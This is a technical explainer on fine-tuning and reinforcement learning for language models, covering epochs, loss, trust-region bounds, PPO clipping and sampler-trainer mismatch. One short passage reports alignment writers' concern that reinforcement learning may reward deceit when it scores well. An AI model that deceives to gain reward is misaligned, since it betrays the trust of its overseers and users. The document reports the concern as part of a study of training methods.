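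Held-out loss is still a useful guide to output quality when the base model, dataset and training method are held constant. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model grade the outputs of 220 fine-tuned models. Under those conditions, models with lower loss tended to get better grades, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relationship did not hold between model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but got worse grades.

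### Repeating the data

An epoch is one pass through the training set. Repeating the data lets the model memorise particular answers, so the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss eventually rises. In the customer tasks that O'Neill and colleagues studied, this happened after about two epochs. Further epochs did not improve graded quality and weakened the models' general ability to follow instructions. More examples lowered the loss but did not make a third epoch worthwhile.

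Many more epochs can help when the training examples are long reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem over thousands of tokens. Kopiczko and colleagues trained three base models for a fixed budget of 51,200 updates, with one example per update, and varied the number of different examples. The table shows average accuracy (%) on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

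| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B's accuracy more than doubled and then levelled off. Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at eight epochs and later fell to less than half of its peak. Because the budget was fixed, more epochs also meant fewer different examples, and either could have caused the decline. The best number of epochs depends on the model. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every training token correctly, which for Qwen3-4B happened between 8 and 16 epochs.

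Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B completed 24 per cent of its answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89 per cent after 32 epochs. Unfinished answers score zero, which may help explain why repetition helped so much more here than in the customer tasks.

Olmo3-7B's held-out loss rose substantially over the same range in which its accuracy improved. A correct solution can be written in many ways, and a model that concentrates probability on its own wording has a high loss on solutions worded differently, even if it would have reached the right answer itself.

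A developer who stopped training when held-out loss began to rise would therefore have missed most of the improvement. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) also found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that extra epochs raised both accuracy and held-out loss, but models with higher held-out loss then gained less from RL.

### When a little reasoning data hurts

Small models can also get worse at first when they learn from long reasoning traces. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-following models on 8,000 to 220,000 mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They trained a separate copy of each model for each dataset size.

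Fine-tuning on 8,000 examples lowered Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 50 to 45 per cent. With 16,000 examples its accuracy was well above the starting point, and with 32,000 it reached 66 per cent. Gemma-3-1B started at 24 per cent, lost about three quarters of that with 8,000 examples, and recovered only to 15 per cent even with 220,000. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, also ended below where it started.

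Luo and colleagues think the models learned the style of the traces before the skill. After 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen answers in which the model reflected on its own work rose from under 5 per cent to about 75 per cent. For the two Qwen models whose answer lengths they report, the reflective answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. To separate the effect of length from that of mathematical knowledge, they wrote 400 arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations each. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them fell by 30 per cent, while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The longer answers repeated calculations and contained new mistakes.

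Training on the larger datasets probably also took more steps, so the recovery may not have required new examples. Experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that more passes through the first 8,000 examples might have produced some of the recovery, at least in the larger models. Developers can also choose simpler data. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B scored over 10 points lower on two mathematics benchmarks after training on long traces than on short ones, while larger models tended to do better with the long ones.

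### Longer pretraining

A better pretrained model does not always make a better fine-tuned one. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on the same conversations, tuning the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. The pretrained model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and did about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion. The researchers did not see this effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

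To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. At first the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this growing fragility, but eventually it did not.

Rofin and colleagues attribute the problem more to the learning rate, which developers usually reduce towards the end of pretraining. A lower rate raises the limit $2/\eta$ and lets the model move into sharper regions of the loss, where a fine-tuning step that would be safe in a flatter region is more disruptive. In SmolLM3-3B, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. Fine-tuning also did more damage to the model's general abilities from that point. The timing suggests a causal link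 but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't prove one.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea more directly by pretraining models with and without the final reduction in learning rate. At 8 billion parameters, the model without the reduction scored 0.8 points below the best alternative before SFT and 1.1 points above the best alternative afterwards. At 1 billion parameters, its advantage after SFT was only 0.3 points. The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation, because the small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained all ended with a rate of zero, and the ones trained longer were still more fragile.

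### When the model continues its own text

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns only to continue reference answers, but when it is used it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. Jiang and colleagues point out that SFT shares this weakness with behaviour cloning, where the system can drift into situations the expert never encountered.

Suppose a model gets one token in a thousand wrong when it follows reference text. Over 100 tokens, that is 0.1 errors on average. If the model instead generates its own text, and every token after its first error is also wrong, the expected number of wrong tokens is nearly 5. For short answers, this worst-case number grows roughly with the square of the length. Real models can often correct a mistake, so the average case is much milder.

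The SFT loss limits how much errors can compound over a long answer. Let $\delta$ be the average amount by which the model's loss on a whole answer exceeds the lowest that any model could achieve on data from the same source. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's success rate on similar prompts can differ from the source's by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. If $\delta$ is 0.02 nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, however long the answer is.

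However, $\delta$ adds up over tokens. Even an excess of 0.001 nats per token becomes 5 nats over a trace of 5,000 tokens, and the inequality then guarantees nothing. This is another reason why accuracy can change sharply while loss per token changes smoothly.

Theorists argue that next-token prediction need not accumulate errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the errors seen in practice more likely come from an imperfect fit, caused by the architecture, the data or the optimisation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) adds that next-token training can avoid error amplification entirely if the model can represent the source of the data exactly. Otherwise, errors can grow with sequence length, and there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can reduce this growth. A small model imitating a much larger one, as in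 the experiments by Luo and colleagues, probably cannot represent its source exactly.

### How predictable is the result?

Some writers on AI alignment consider the outcome of supervised training "far more predictable, stable, and easy to reason about" than that of RL. They worry that RL may reinforce unwanted behaviour, such as deceit, if that behaviour scores well. Both methods train language models by gradient descent, so any difference has to come from the data and the objective, though these writers sometimes contrast RL with gradient descent.

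Held-out loss usually improves steadily during supervised fine-tuning. With fresh data and a moderate learning rate, developers can forecast it from smaller runs. They can also inspect every reference answer before training starts. If the model fits the distribution of reference answers closely enough, Pinsker's inequality limits how far its behaviour on similar prompts can differ from that distribution.

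The inequality does not cover unfamiliar prompts, and the evidence there is mixed. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe one experiment in which performance on unfamiliar tasks fell and then recovered during training, and another in which it rose and then fell. They suggest that the choice of tasks may explain the difference.

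Reading the data also does not always reveal what a model will learn from it. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on reasoning traces that all ended in a wrong answer, and another on traces that ended correctly. After 16 epochs, the copy trained on wrong answers scored 29.3 per cent on GPQA and the other scored 23.4 per cent, possibly because the failed traces came from harder problems.

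## When a reinforcement learning update is guaranteed to improve the model

The descent lemma also applies to a smooth expected reward, so gradient ascent on the exact expected reward improves a model at every step if the steps are small enough. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) acknowledge that policy gradient methods have this guarantee before criticising them. The guarantee is hard to apply in RL because developers estimate the gradient from a limited number of answers, and the update then changes the model that generated them.

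### Errors from sampling

In the earlier example, where the wrong answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 and the correct one 0.1, an exact RL step raised the success rate to 0.114. Suppose the software instead samples one answer and subtracts a baseline of 0.1 from its reward. If it draws the second wrong answer, the advantage is −0.1, and a step of size 1 makes that answer less likely. The step also raises the other two logits in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.07 for the first wrong answer but only 0.01 for the correct one, so the success rate falls to 0.097.

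A smaller step would lower the success rate less, but would still lower it. Averaged over the three possible draws, the success rate rises to about 0.12, even though one draw in five lowers it.

Larger batches make bad steps rarer in both RL and SFT, but RL can need far more samples. In one example from Kakade and Langford, an agent must walk along a line of 50 states to reach a reward, and two of its three actions move it away from the reward. An agent acting at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to get there. Until it does, its estimated gradient is zero, which is close to the true gradient in size but doesn't show which way to change the policy.

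The conservative policy iteration algorithm improves its performance measure at every update with high probability, even allowing for sampling error. Each update moves only part of the way towards a better candidate policy by mixing it with the current one, and the algorithm stops when it can no longer confirm an improvement. However, the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the number of actions, and for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that square is ten billion.

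### The performance difference identity

Even with unlimited samples, a large update can fail because the samples come from the old policy. Kakade and Langford proved an identity that makes this precise and is easy to derive for language models.

Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi$ the updated policy. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$, and let $V(s_t)$ be the expected reward if $\mu$ finishes the answer from there. The advantage of the next token is the amount by which it changes this expectation:

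$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Unlike in GRPO, each token has its own advantage. Adding up the advantages over a whole answer cancels every intermediate value and leaves $R(y) - V(x)$, the actual reward minus the reward that $\mu$ expects on that prompt. Averaging over answers written by $\pi$ gives the identity:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, y_t)\right]$$

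If the new policy's average advantage is zero or more at every prefix, the new policy cannot be worse than the old one. But the average runs over prefixes that the new policy writes, and developers only have answers from the old one. They therefore use a surrogate, which takes prefixes from $\mu$ and reweights each token by its importance ratio $\rho_t$:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\sum_t \rho_t\, A(s_t, y_t)\right]$$

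The surrogate predicts the change in expected reward. When the new and old policies are equal, the surrogate is zero and its gradient equals the gradient of the expected reward, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the expected reward.

For example, suppose a solution has two places where the model can flip a sign, and the answer is correct only if it flips exactly one. Before the update, the model flips each sign independently with probability 0.1, so its success rate is 0.18. Flipping either sign more often seems to help, because the model usually leaves the other one alone. The table shows the effect of an update that raises both probabilities together.

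| New probability of each flip | Success rate | Actual change | Change predicted by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.32 | +0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | −0.085 | +1.36 |

In the last row, the surrogate predicts that the success rate will rise by 1.36, which is impossible because the rate cannot exceed 1, and the model actually gets worse. The surrogate evaluates each change as if the rest of the answer still came from the old policy. If the update moves each probability by $\varepsilon$, the prediction is too high by exactly $2\varepsilon^2$.

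### The TRPO lower bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) turned this observation into a general guarantee in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. They measured the distance between policies by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It equals the probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Their bound discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ and has a penalty proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. Language model training normally doesn't discount, and with $\gamma = 1$ the penalty is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for answers of at most $T$ tokens. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is

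$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \geq L(\pi) - 2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest total variation at any prefix. The penalty depends on $\varepsilon^2$ because the surrogate is wrong only if the two policies would choose differently at two or more places. An answer has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of places, and the bound allows an error of $4\varepsilon^2$ for each.

Maximising the right-hand side can't make the model worse. That side is zero if the policy stays the same, so its maximum is at least zero, and the true change is at least as large as that maximum. In the sign example, the predicted gain is $1.6\varepsilon$ and the penalty is $4\varepsilon^2$. The best choice is $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which raises the flip probability to 0.3. This guarantees a gain of at least 0.16, and the actual gain is 0.24. Repeating the procedure raises the success rate to 0.48 and then 0.495, approaching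 0.5, the highest rate possible when the two flips are independent and have the same probability.

The practical algorithm, TRPO, departs from this theory in three ways. The theoretical penalty makes steps extremely small, so TRPO instead maximises the surrogate within a fixed limit on KL divergence. It limits the average divergence over states because a separate limit at every state is impractical. It also ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

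The method still worked well on the small networks of its time. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues used it to train simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and reported that it tended to improve monotonically with little tuning. Their learning curves for these tasks averaged five runs, which can hide dips in single runs. They could test a limit on the maximum divergence only on a simple pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower than with a limit on the average divergence.

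### What PPO clipping keeps

PPO keeps the surrogate but replaces the divergence limit with clipping. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximate trust region that avoids TRPO's heavier computation. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. But the surrogate can be far above the true change in performance, as in the sign example, so the clipped objective is not a lower bound on performance.

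Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves either, because gradients from other tokens change the shared weights and can still shift a clipped token's probability.

Even keeping every ratio within 0.2 of 1 would not restore the guarantee for long answers. Total variation is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$, so it could still be 0.1 at a prefix. For an answer of 4,096 tokens, the penalty in the bound would then be about 335,000. Bringing the penalty below 1 would require every ratio to stay within about 0.0003 of 1.

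Clipping also keeps the gradient when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose a token in a low-scoring answer had a probability of 0.001 under the sampling policy and has 0.9 under the policy being trained. The ratio of these probabilities, 900, then multiplies the token's gradient. This is sensible when training has really made a bad token too likely. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that such a ratio can also come from numerical differences between the sampling and training software, which then cause a very large mistaken update.

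### Tighter bounds for long answers

Li and colleagues also tried to make the theoretical guarantee useful for long answers. They start from $\delta$, the largest KL divergence between the two policies at any prefix. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance at each prefix is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, so the classical penalty is at most $T(T-1)\delta$. With 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$, this bound is about 1,677, while the reward cannot exceed 1.

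The classical argument assumes that the distribution of prefixes drifts in proportion to the number of tokens already written. Li and colleagues add up the KL divergence over tokens and then apply Pinsker's inequality to the total, so their bound on the drift grows only with the square root of that number. This reduces the penalty to $\frac{4}{3}T^{3/2}\delta$, or 35.0 in the same example. Further assumptions about the whole answer reduce it more.

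| What the bound uses | Growth with length | Bound for 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest KL per token (0.0001), classical argument | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| The same, with the slower drift | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Also a KL of 0.01 over the whole answer | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Total variation of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 over the whole answer | $T$ | 4.1 |

The paper calls its guarantees the first "non-vacuous" ones for long-horizon RL on language models, but these numbers don't support that description. The theorem certifies an update only if the predicted gain exceeds the bound, and a reward between 0 and 1 can't actually rise by 4.1. In the last row, the assumptions are more informative than the bound, because if the total variation over whole answers is 0.05, the expected reward can't change by more than 0.05 in either direction.

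The formula $\frac{4}{3}T^{3/2}\delta$ falls below 1 only when $\delta$ is under about 0.000003, roughly 35 times smaller than in the example. Certifying a predicted gain of one percentage point would require $\delta$ to be a hundred times smaller still. The reduction from 1,677 to 4.1 is nevertheless mathematical progress. For answers of 100 tokens, the formula gives a more useful 0.13.

### Why limiting the average is not enough

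All these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any prefix, which developers can't measure because a model can reach too many prefixes to check. The average divergence is easy to estimate, but it can be small even when the model's behaviour has changed completely at a rare prefix. Li and colleagues prove this with an example in which one prefix occurs with probability $p$ and has a KL divergence of 1, while the divergence at every other prefix is zero. As $p$ shrinks, the average approaches zero but the maximum stays at 1.

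Suppose the problem in the sign example is one prompt in 10,000, and an update raises both of its flip probabilities to 0.95 and changes nothing else. The total variation per answer, summed over tokens, averages only 0.00017. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.000136, but the expected reward falls by 0.0000085. Making the prompt rarer shrinks all three numbers by the same factor, so no limit on the average total variation, however small, would ensure that a predicted gain is real.

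Limiting the average divergence between the old and new policies caps how much damage one update can do. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a worst-case limit on that damage for trust regions based on average KL, and adds that such steps usually improve the policy. Qi and colleagues also give a second bound, which subtracts four times the summed average divergence from the predicted gain. By their formulas, the predicted gain is at most twice that divergence, so the bound is negative for any update that changes the policy. It can therefore limit a loss but can't guarantee an improvement.

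*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives guaranteed improvement from a penalty on average divergence, but the penalty multiplies that average by the largest expected advantage at any state, which is again a worst case.

### Masking whole answers

Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, an algorithm that compares the two policies' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position of each sampled answer. If the KL divergence between them exceeds a threshold at any position, the entire answer contributes nothing to the update. They argue that masking single tokens isn't enough, because it changes the gradient but leaves the two policies as far apart as before.

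Masking whole answers doesn't bring the policies closer either. If every reachable prefix is within the threshold, masking removes nothing, and if some prefix is not, the bound doesn't apply. As the paper acknowledges, masking can therefore test whether the condition for the guarantee holds but cannot make it hold. Li and colleagues recommend that at least 70 per cent of answers pass, though strictly even one rejected answer shows that the condition fails.

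They also give a bound that does not need the condition. It takes the predicted gain and subtracts the rejection rate, the total variation over whole answers, and a bound on the surrogate's error on accepted answers. But the true gain on accepted answers cannot exceed that total variation, so the bound is never above zero.

The practical case for masking is better. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on the 2025 AIME. PPO clipping made training less stable than reweighting tokens without clipping. Masking kept training stable with either a limit of 0.05 on the largest KL in an answer or a limit of 0.001 on the average. When the limits were doubled, neither was enough alone, but using both kept training stable.

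The experiments used one model and one benchmark, and their thresholds were far looser than the theory requires. A threshold of 0.05 is about 17,000 times the value at which the $T^{3/2}$ bound falls below 1. Masking probably helped by removing a few very damaging updates, which the paper lists as one of the purposes of masking.

Long answers are more likely to fail the test. If each token has one chance in 10,000 of exceeding the threshold, about 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers pass but only 14 per cent of 20,000-token answers do. Li and colleagues propose variants that use averages over the answer to reduce this bias, but these variants have a weaker guarantee.

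### Limiting divergence instead of the ratio

Qi and colleagues criticise PPO for limiting the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities rather than the amount of probability that moves. PPO clips an increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 because the ratio is 100, even though only about 0.01 of probability has moved. With a clipping range of 0.2, it allows a drop from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 0.19, because the ratio is 0.81.

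The proposed alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), blocks an update when it would move a token's probability further from its value under the sampling policy and the estimated divergence is already above a threshold. Comparing probabilities across the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version estimates divergence from the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

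The stability test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100 per cent on them. Two methods without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO, which limits how far an update can move the policy, came close to 100 per cent. The limit worked only when distance was measured from the policy that had produced the samples, as the theorem requires.

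To find the cause of the collapses, they took one of the unstable methods and blocked only updates on badly scoring answers where a token's probability was already at least 0.5 below its value at sampling. These made up at most 0.5 per cent of updates, but blocking them kept training stable. Raising the threshold to 0.8 made the block too weak to prevent instability. The classical bound falls below 1 for 4,096 tokens only if no distribution moves by more than about 0.00017, so the limit that prevented collapse in practice was thousands of times looser.

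*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares many such limits in one framework, varying both the measure of divergence and the method of estimating it from a sampled token. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics and four programming benchmarks. DAPO is a GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit, and RIPO is an earlier method from the same group.

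| Method | What it limits for each sampled token | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | Change in the ratio | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | Change in the logarithm of the ratio | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | Change in probability | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | Squared change in the ratio, times the old probability | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| Best new combination | Change in the logarithm of the ratio, times the old probability | 41.5 | 59.7 |

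Cai and colleagues repeated each evaluation eight times, but this doesn't measure variation between training runs, so the one-point lead over RIPO in mathematics is weak evidence of a real difference. The lead over GRPO is much larger.

The paper proves an improvement bound for a broad family of divergences, but the bound again depends on the largest divergence at any state, which none of these methods controls. It therefore doesn't establish that a more faithful trust region explains that advantage. The thresholds suggest that the advantage may come from looser limits on updates instead. In this comparison, DPPO allows a change of 0.2 in probability, which is at least as permissive as GRPO's rule for every token. A token with probability 0.99 can fall to 0.79 under either rule, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 under GRPO, compared with 0.1 under DPPO, where a separate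 cap on the ratio stops it. RIPO and the best new combination are also at least as permissive as the ratio rules they modify.

The better methods in this comparison therefore loosened the limits on rare tokens without tightening those on common ones. Qi and colleagues similarly found that removing clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made a small model learn faster. These results are good evidence that ratio clipping discards useful updates, but the changes don't bring training closer to the conditions for guaranteed improvement.

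Developers often compress a model after training, for example by removing some of its parts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, found that removing 20 per cent of the channels in one type of layer nearly destroyed an RL-trained agent's performance on a simulated shopping task. They extend the TRPO bound to policies with random disturbances. An update improves the disturbed policy with a chosen probability if the guaranteed average gain is large enough compared with its standard deviation, about 4.4 times as large for a probability of 95 per cent. Their practical algorithm still uses PPO clipping.

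### Training without a guarantee

An update without a guarantee can make the model worse, but that doesn't mean it probably will. The bounds hold for every reward and every pair of policies at a given distance, so they must allow for thousands of token changes that interfere with one another, as the two sign flips do. In ordinary text, many changes are harmless rewordings. TRPO usually improved its policies even though it didn't meet the conditions of its own theorem. In the programming experiments described earlier, three RL runs of a 32-billion-parameter model ended with nearly the same accuracy.

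Developers could check each update by testing the model before and after it, but small improvements take many answers to detect. Distinguishing 61 per cent accuracy from 60 per cent by two standard errors takes about 19,000 independent answers from each model. Cai and colleagues used 1,024 answers for each round of training. Developers therefore accept many updates without knowing whether each one helped, and have to estimate the risk of failure from complete training runs.

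## Sampling from one version of the model and updating another

The guarantees in the previous section are based on comparing the policy being trained with the policy that generated the answers, and they assume that developers know both exactly. In practice, one program generates the answers and another computes the updates. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same model, and the answers often come from weights that are several updates old.

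### Two programs and old answers

Sampling is the slowest part of RL on language models. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took about 70 per cent of training time for one 32-billion-parameter model. Developers therefore sample with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which generates text quickly for many prompts at once, and compute gradients with a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron.

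Both engines load the same weights but compute slightly different probabilities, because computers round intermediate results and the order of additions affects the rounding. The inference engine works through an answer one token at a time, while the training engine processes all its tokens together, so the two add numbers in different orders. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format that has no value between 2 and 3. In that format, 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 gives 3, but 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 gives 2, because each addition of 0.5 produces 2.5, which rounds back to 2.

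The average difference in token probability is small, but for a few tokens it is very large. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave a probability of 0. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* gives a milder example from its 2026 tests of Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the most likely next token was "that" in the inference engine but a colon and a line break in the training engine.

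Answers also go stale when developers make several updates on one batch. Asynchronous systems make them staler by sampling while training continues, to keep hardware busy. Marek and Ryabinin point out that some programming tasks take minutes and others hours or days, and that a single answer can contain text from several versions of the model.

### Two factors in one ratio

In their work on stabilising RL, Zheng and colleagues of the Qwen team separate these two problems by factoring the importance ratio. For a given token, let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be its probability in the inference engine, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ its probability in the training engine with the same old weights, and $\pi_\theta$ its probability with the current weights. Then

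$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{training-inference mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.50, the training engine gives it 0.40 with the same weights, and two updates raise the training engine's probability to 0.44. The mismatch factor is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, the staleness factor is 0.44/0.40 = 1.1, and the full ratio is 0.44/0.50 = 0.88. Many systems recompute the old probabilities in the training engine, so PPO clipping applies to the staleness factor but not to the mismatch.

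Researchers call training on-policy when each batch of answers comes from the current weights and is used for only one update. The staleness factor is then 1, but the mismatch remains.

### The first-order approximation

The reward belongs to a whole answer, so an exact correction would multiply every token's gradient by the ratio for the whole answer. That ratio is the product of all the token ratios, and it varies too much to be usable. The usual token-level objective gives each token only its own ratio. Zheng and colleagues justify this by writing each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and keeping only the first-order terms:

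$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by the reward and differentiating gives exactly the gradient of the token-level objective. The approximation omits products of two or more deviations, which is why the surrogate failed in the example with two sign flips.

If the ratio is 1.001 at each of 4,096 tokens, the product is about 60, while the first-order formula gives about 5.1. The exact gradient would multiply each token's contribution by about 60, while the token-level gradient multiplies it by 1.001. If the ratio is 1.00001 at every token, the product and the first-order estimate are both about 1.04.

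Real deviations go in both directions and partly cancel, so this example is a severe case. It shows why both factors must stay close to 1 for long answers, but not how close they must be.

### Why supervised fine-tuning has no counterpart

SFT routinely trains on text from people or other models without an importance ratio. The difference between the text's source and the model being trained is far larger than any rounding error, yet training is usually stable. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this to the SFT data staying fixed, while the sampler in RL keeps changing with the model.

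Suppose a prompt has two answers that both earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.5, but a rounding bias in the inference engine raises the first to 0.51. On average, an RL step of size 1 without a baseline raises the first answer's logit by 0.01 and lowers the second's by the same amount. The system then copies the new weights to the inference engine, which again gives the first answer a slightly higher probability than the training engine does. If the bias in the logits stays the same, the first answer's probability in the training engine passes 0.9 after about 170 steps and keeps rising towards 1. With SFT on a fixed dataset in which the first answer makes up 51 per cent of the examples, the probability would settle at 0.51.

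Marek and Ryabinin call this movement drift. Subtracting a baseline removes it in the example, where both advantages become zero, but not in general. Partway through a promising answer, the expected advantage is positive, so training pulls the model towards the sampler's choice of next token even if that token has no effect on the reward.

One test of this explanation used Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the Countdown puzzle with small artificial changes to the sampler's weights. When the sampler stayed fixed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When the sampler was updated to follow the model, training was least stable with those rewards, out of the three kinds tested, and most stable with rewards minus the group average. This supports the idea that updating the sampler causes the problem, although the model was small and the mismatch artificial.

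### Small errors in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models use mixture-of-experts layers, each containing many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In an ordinary, or dense, model, which uses all its weights for every token, a small numerical error usually causes a small change in the output. In a mixture-of-experts model, the same error can make the router send the token to a different expert when two experts have nearly equal scores, and this can change the output a lot.

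*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) measured the mismatch between inference and training engines on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The model generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, the inference engine, and the researchers passed the same text, about 20 million tokens, through Megatron, the training engine. About 10 per cent of routing decisions differed between the engines, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense 8-billion-parameter model. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two between the engines were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

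Updating the weights also changes the routing. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the same 30-billion-parameter family, about 10 per cent of the experts chosen for an answer changed after a single RL update. Routing therefore worsens both factors of the importance ratio.

### Can mismatch alone cause collapse?

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four failed GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a dense model, to use tools while solving problems. Each step used 1,024 answers, with one update per batch in some runs and four in others. All four runs went well for a while, then the gradients suddenly became very large and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. Because even the runs with one update per batch failed, Liu and colleagues suspected the gap between the engines rather than stale data.

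Four failures cannot establish that cause, and rising mismatch could also be a symptom of collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides a better test. Its inference engine, VeXact, performs the same calculations in the same order as the training engine, so it produces identical probabilities. The experiment compared VeXact with vLLM, using REINFORCE with one update per batch to rule out staleness.

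With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until step 280 and then got worse. Its reward on training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. A small dense model was also much more stable with VeXact. Rounding differences between two programs can therefore cause collapse by themselves, at least in mathematics, the only subject tested.

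Using the inference engine's probabilities in the importance ratio reduced the drop in training reward but did not prevent it. In GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B, the reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it eventually fell almost to zero when the ratio used recomputed probabilities, and to about 0.4 when the ratio used the probabilities vLLM had recorded.

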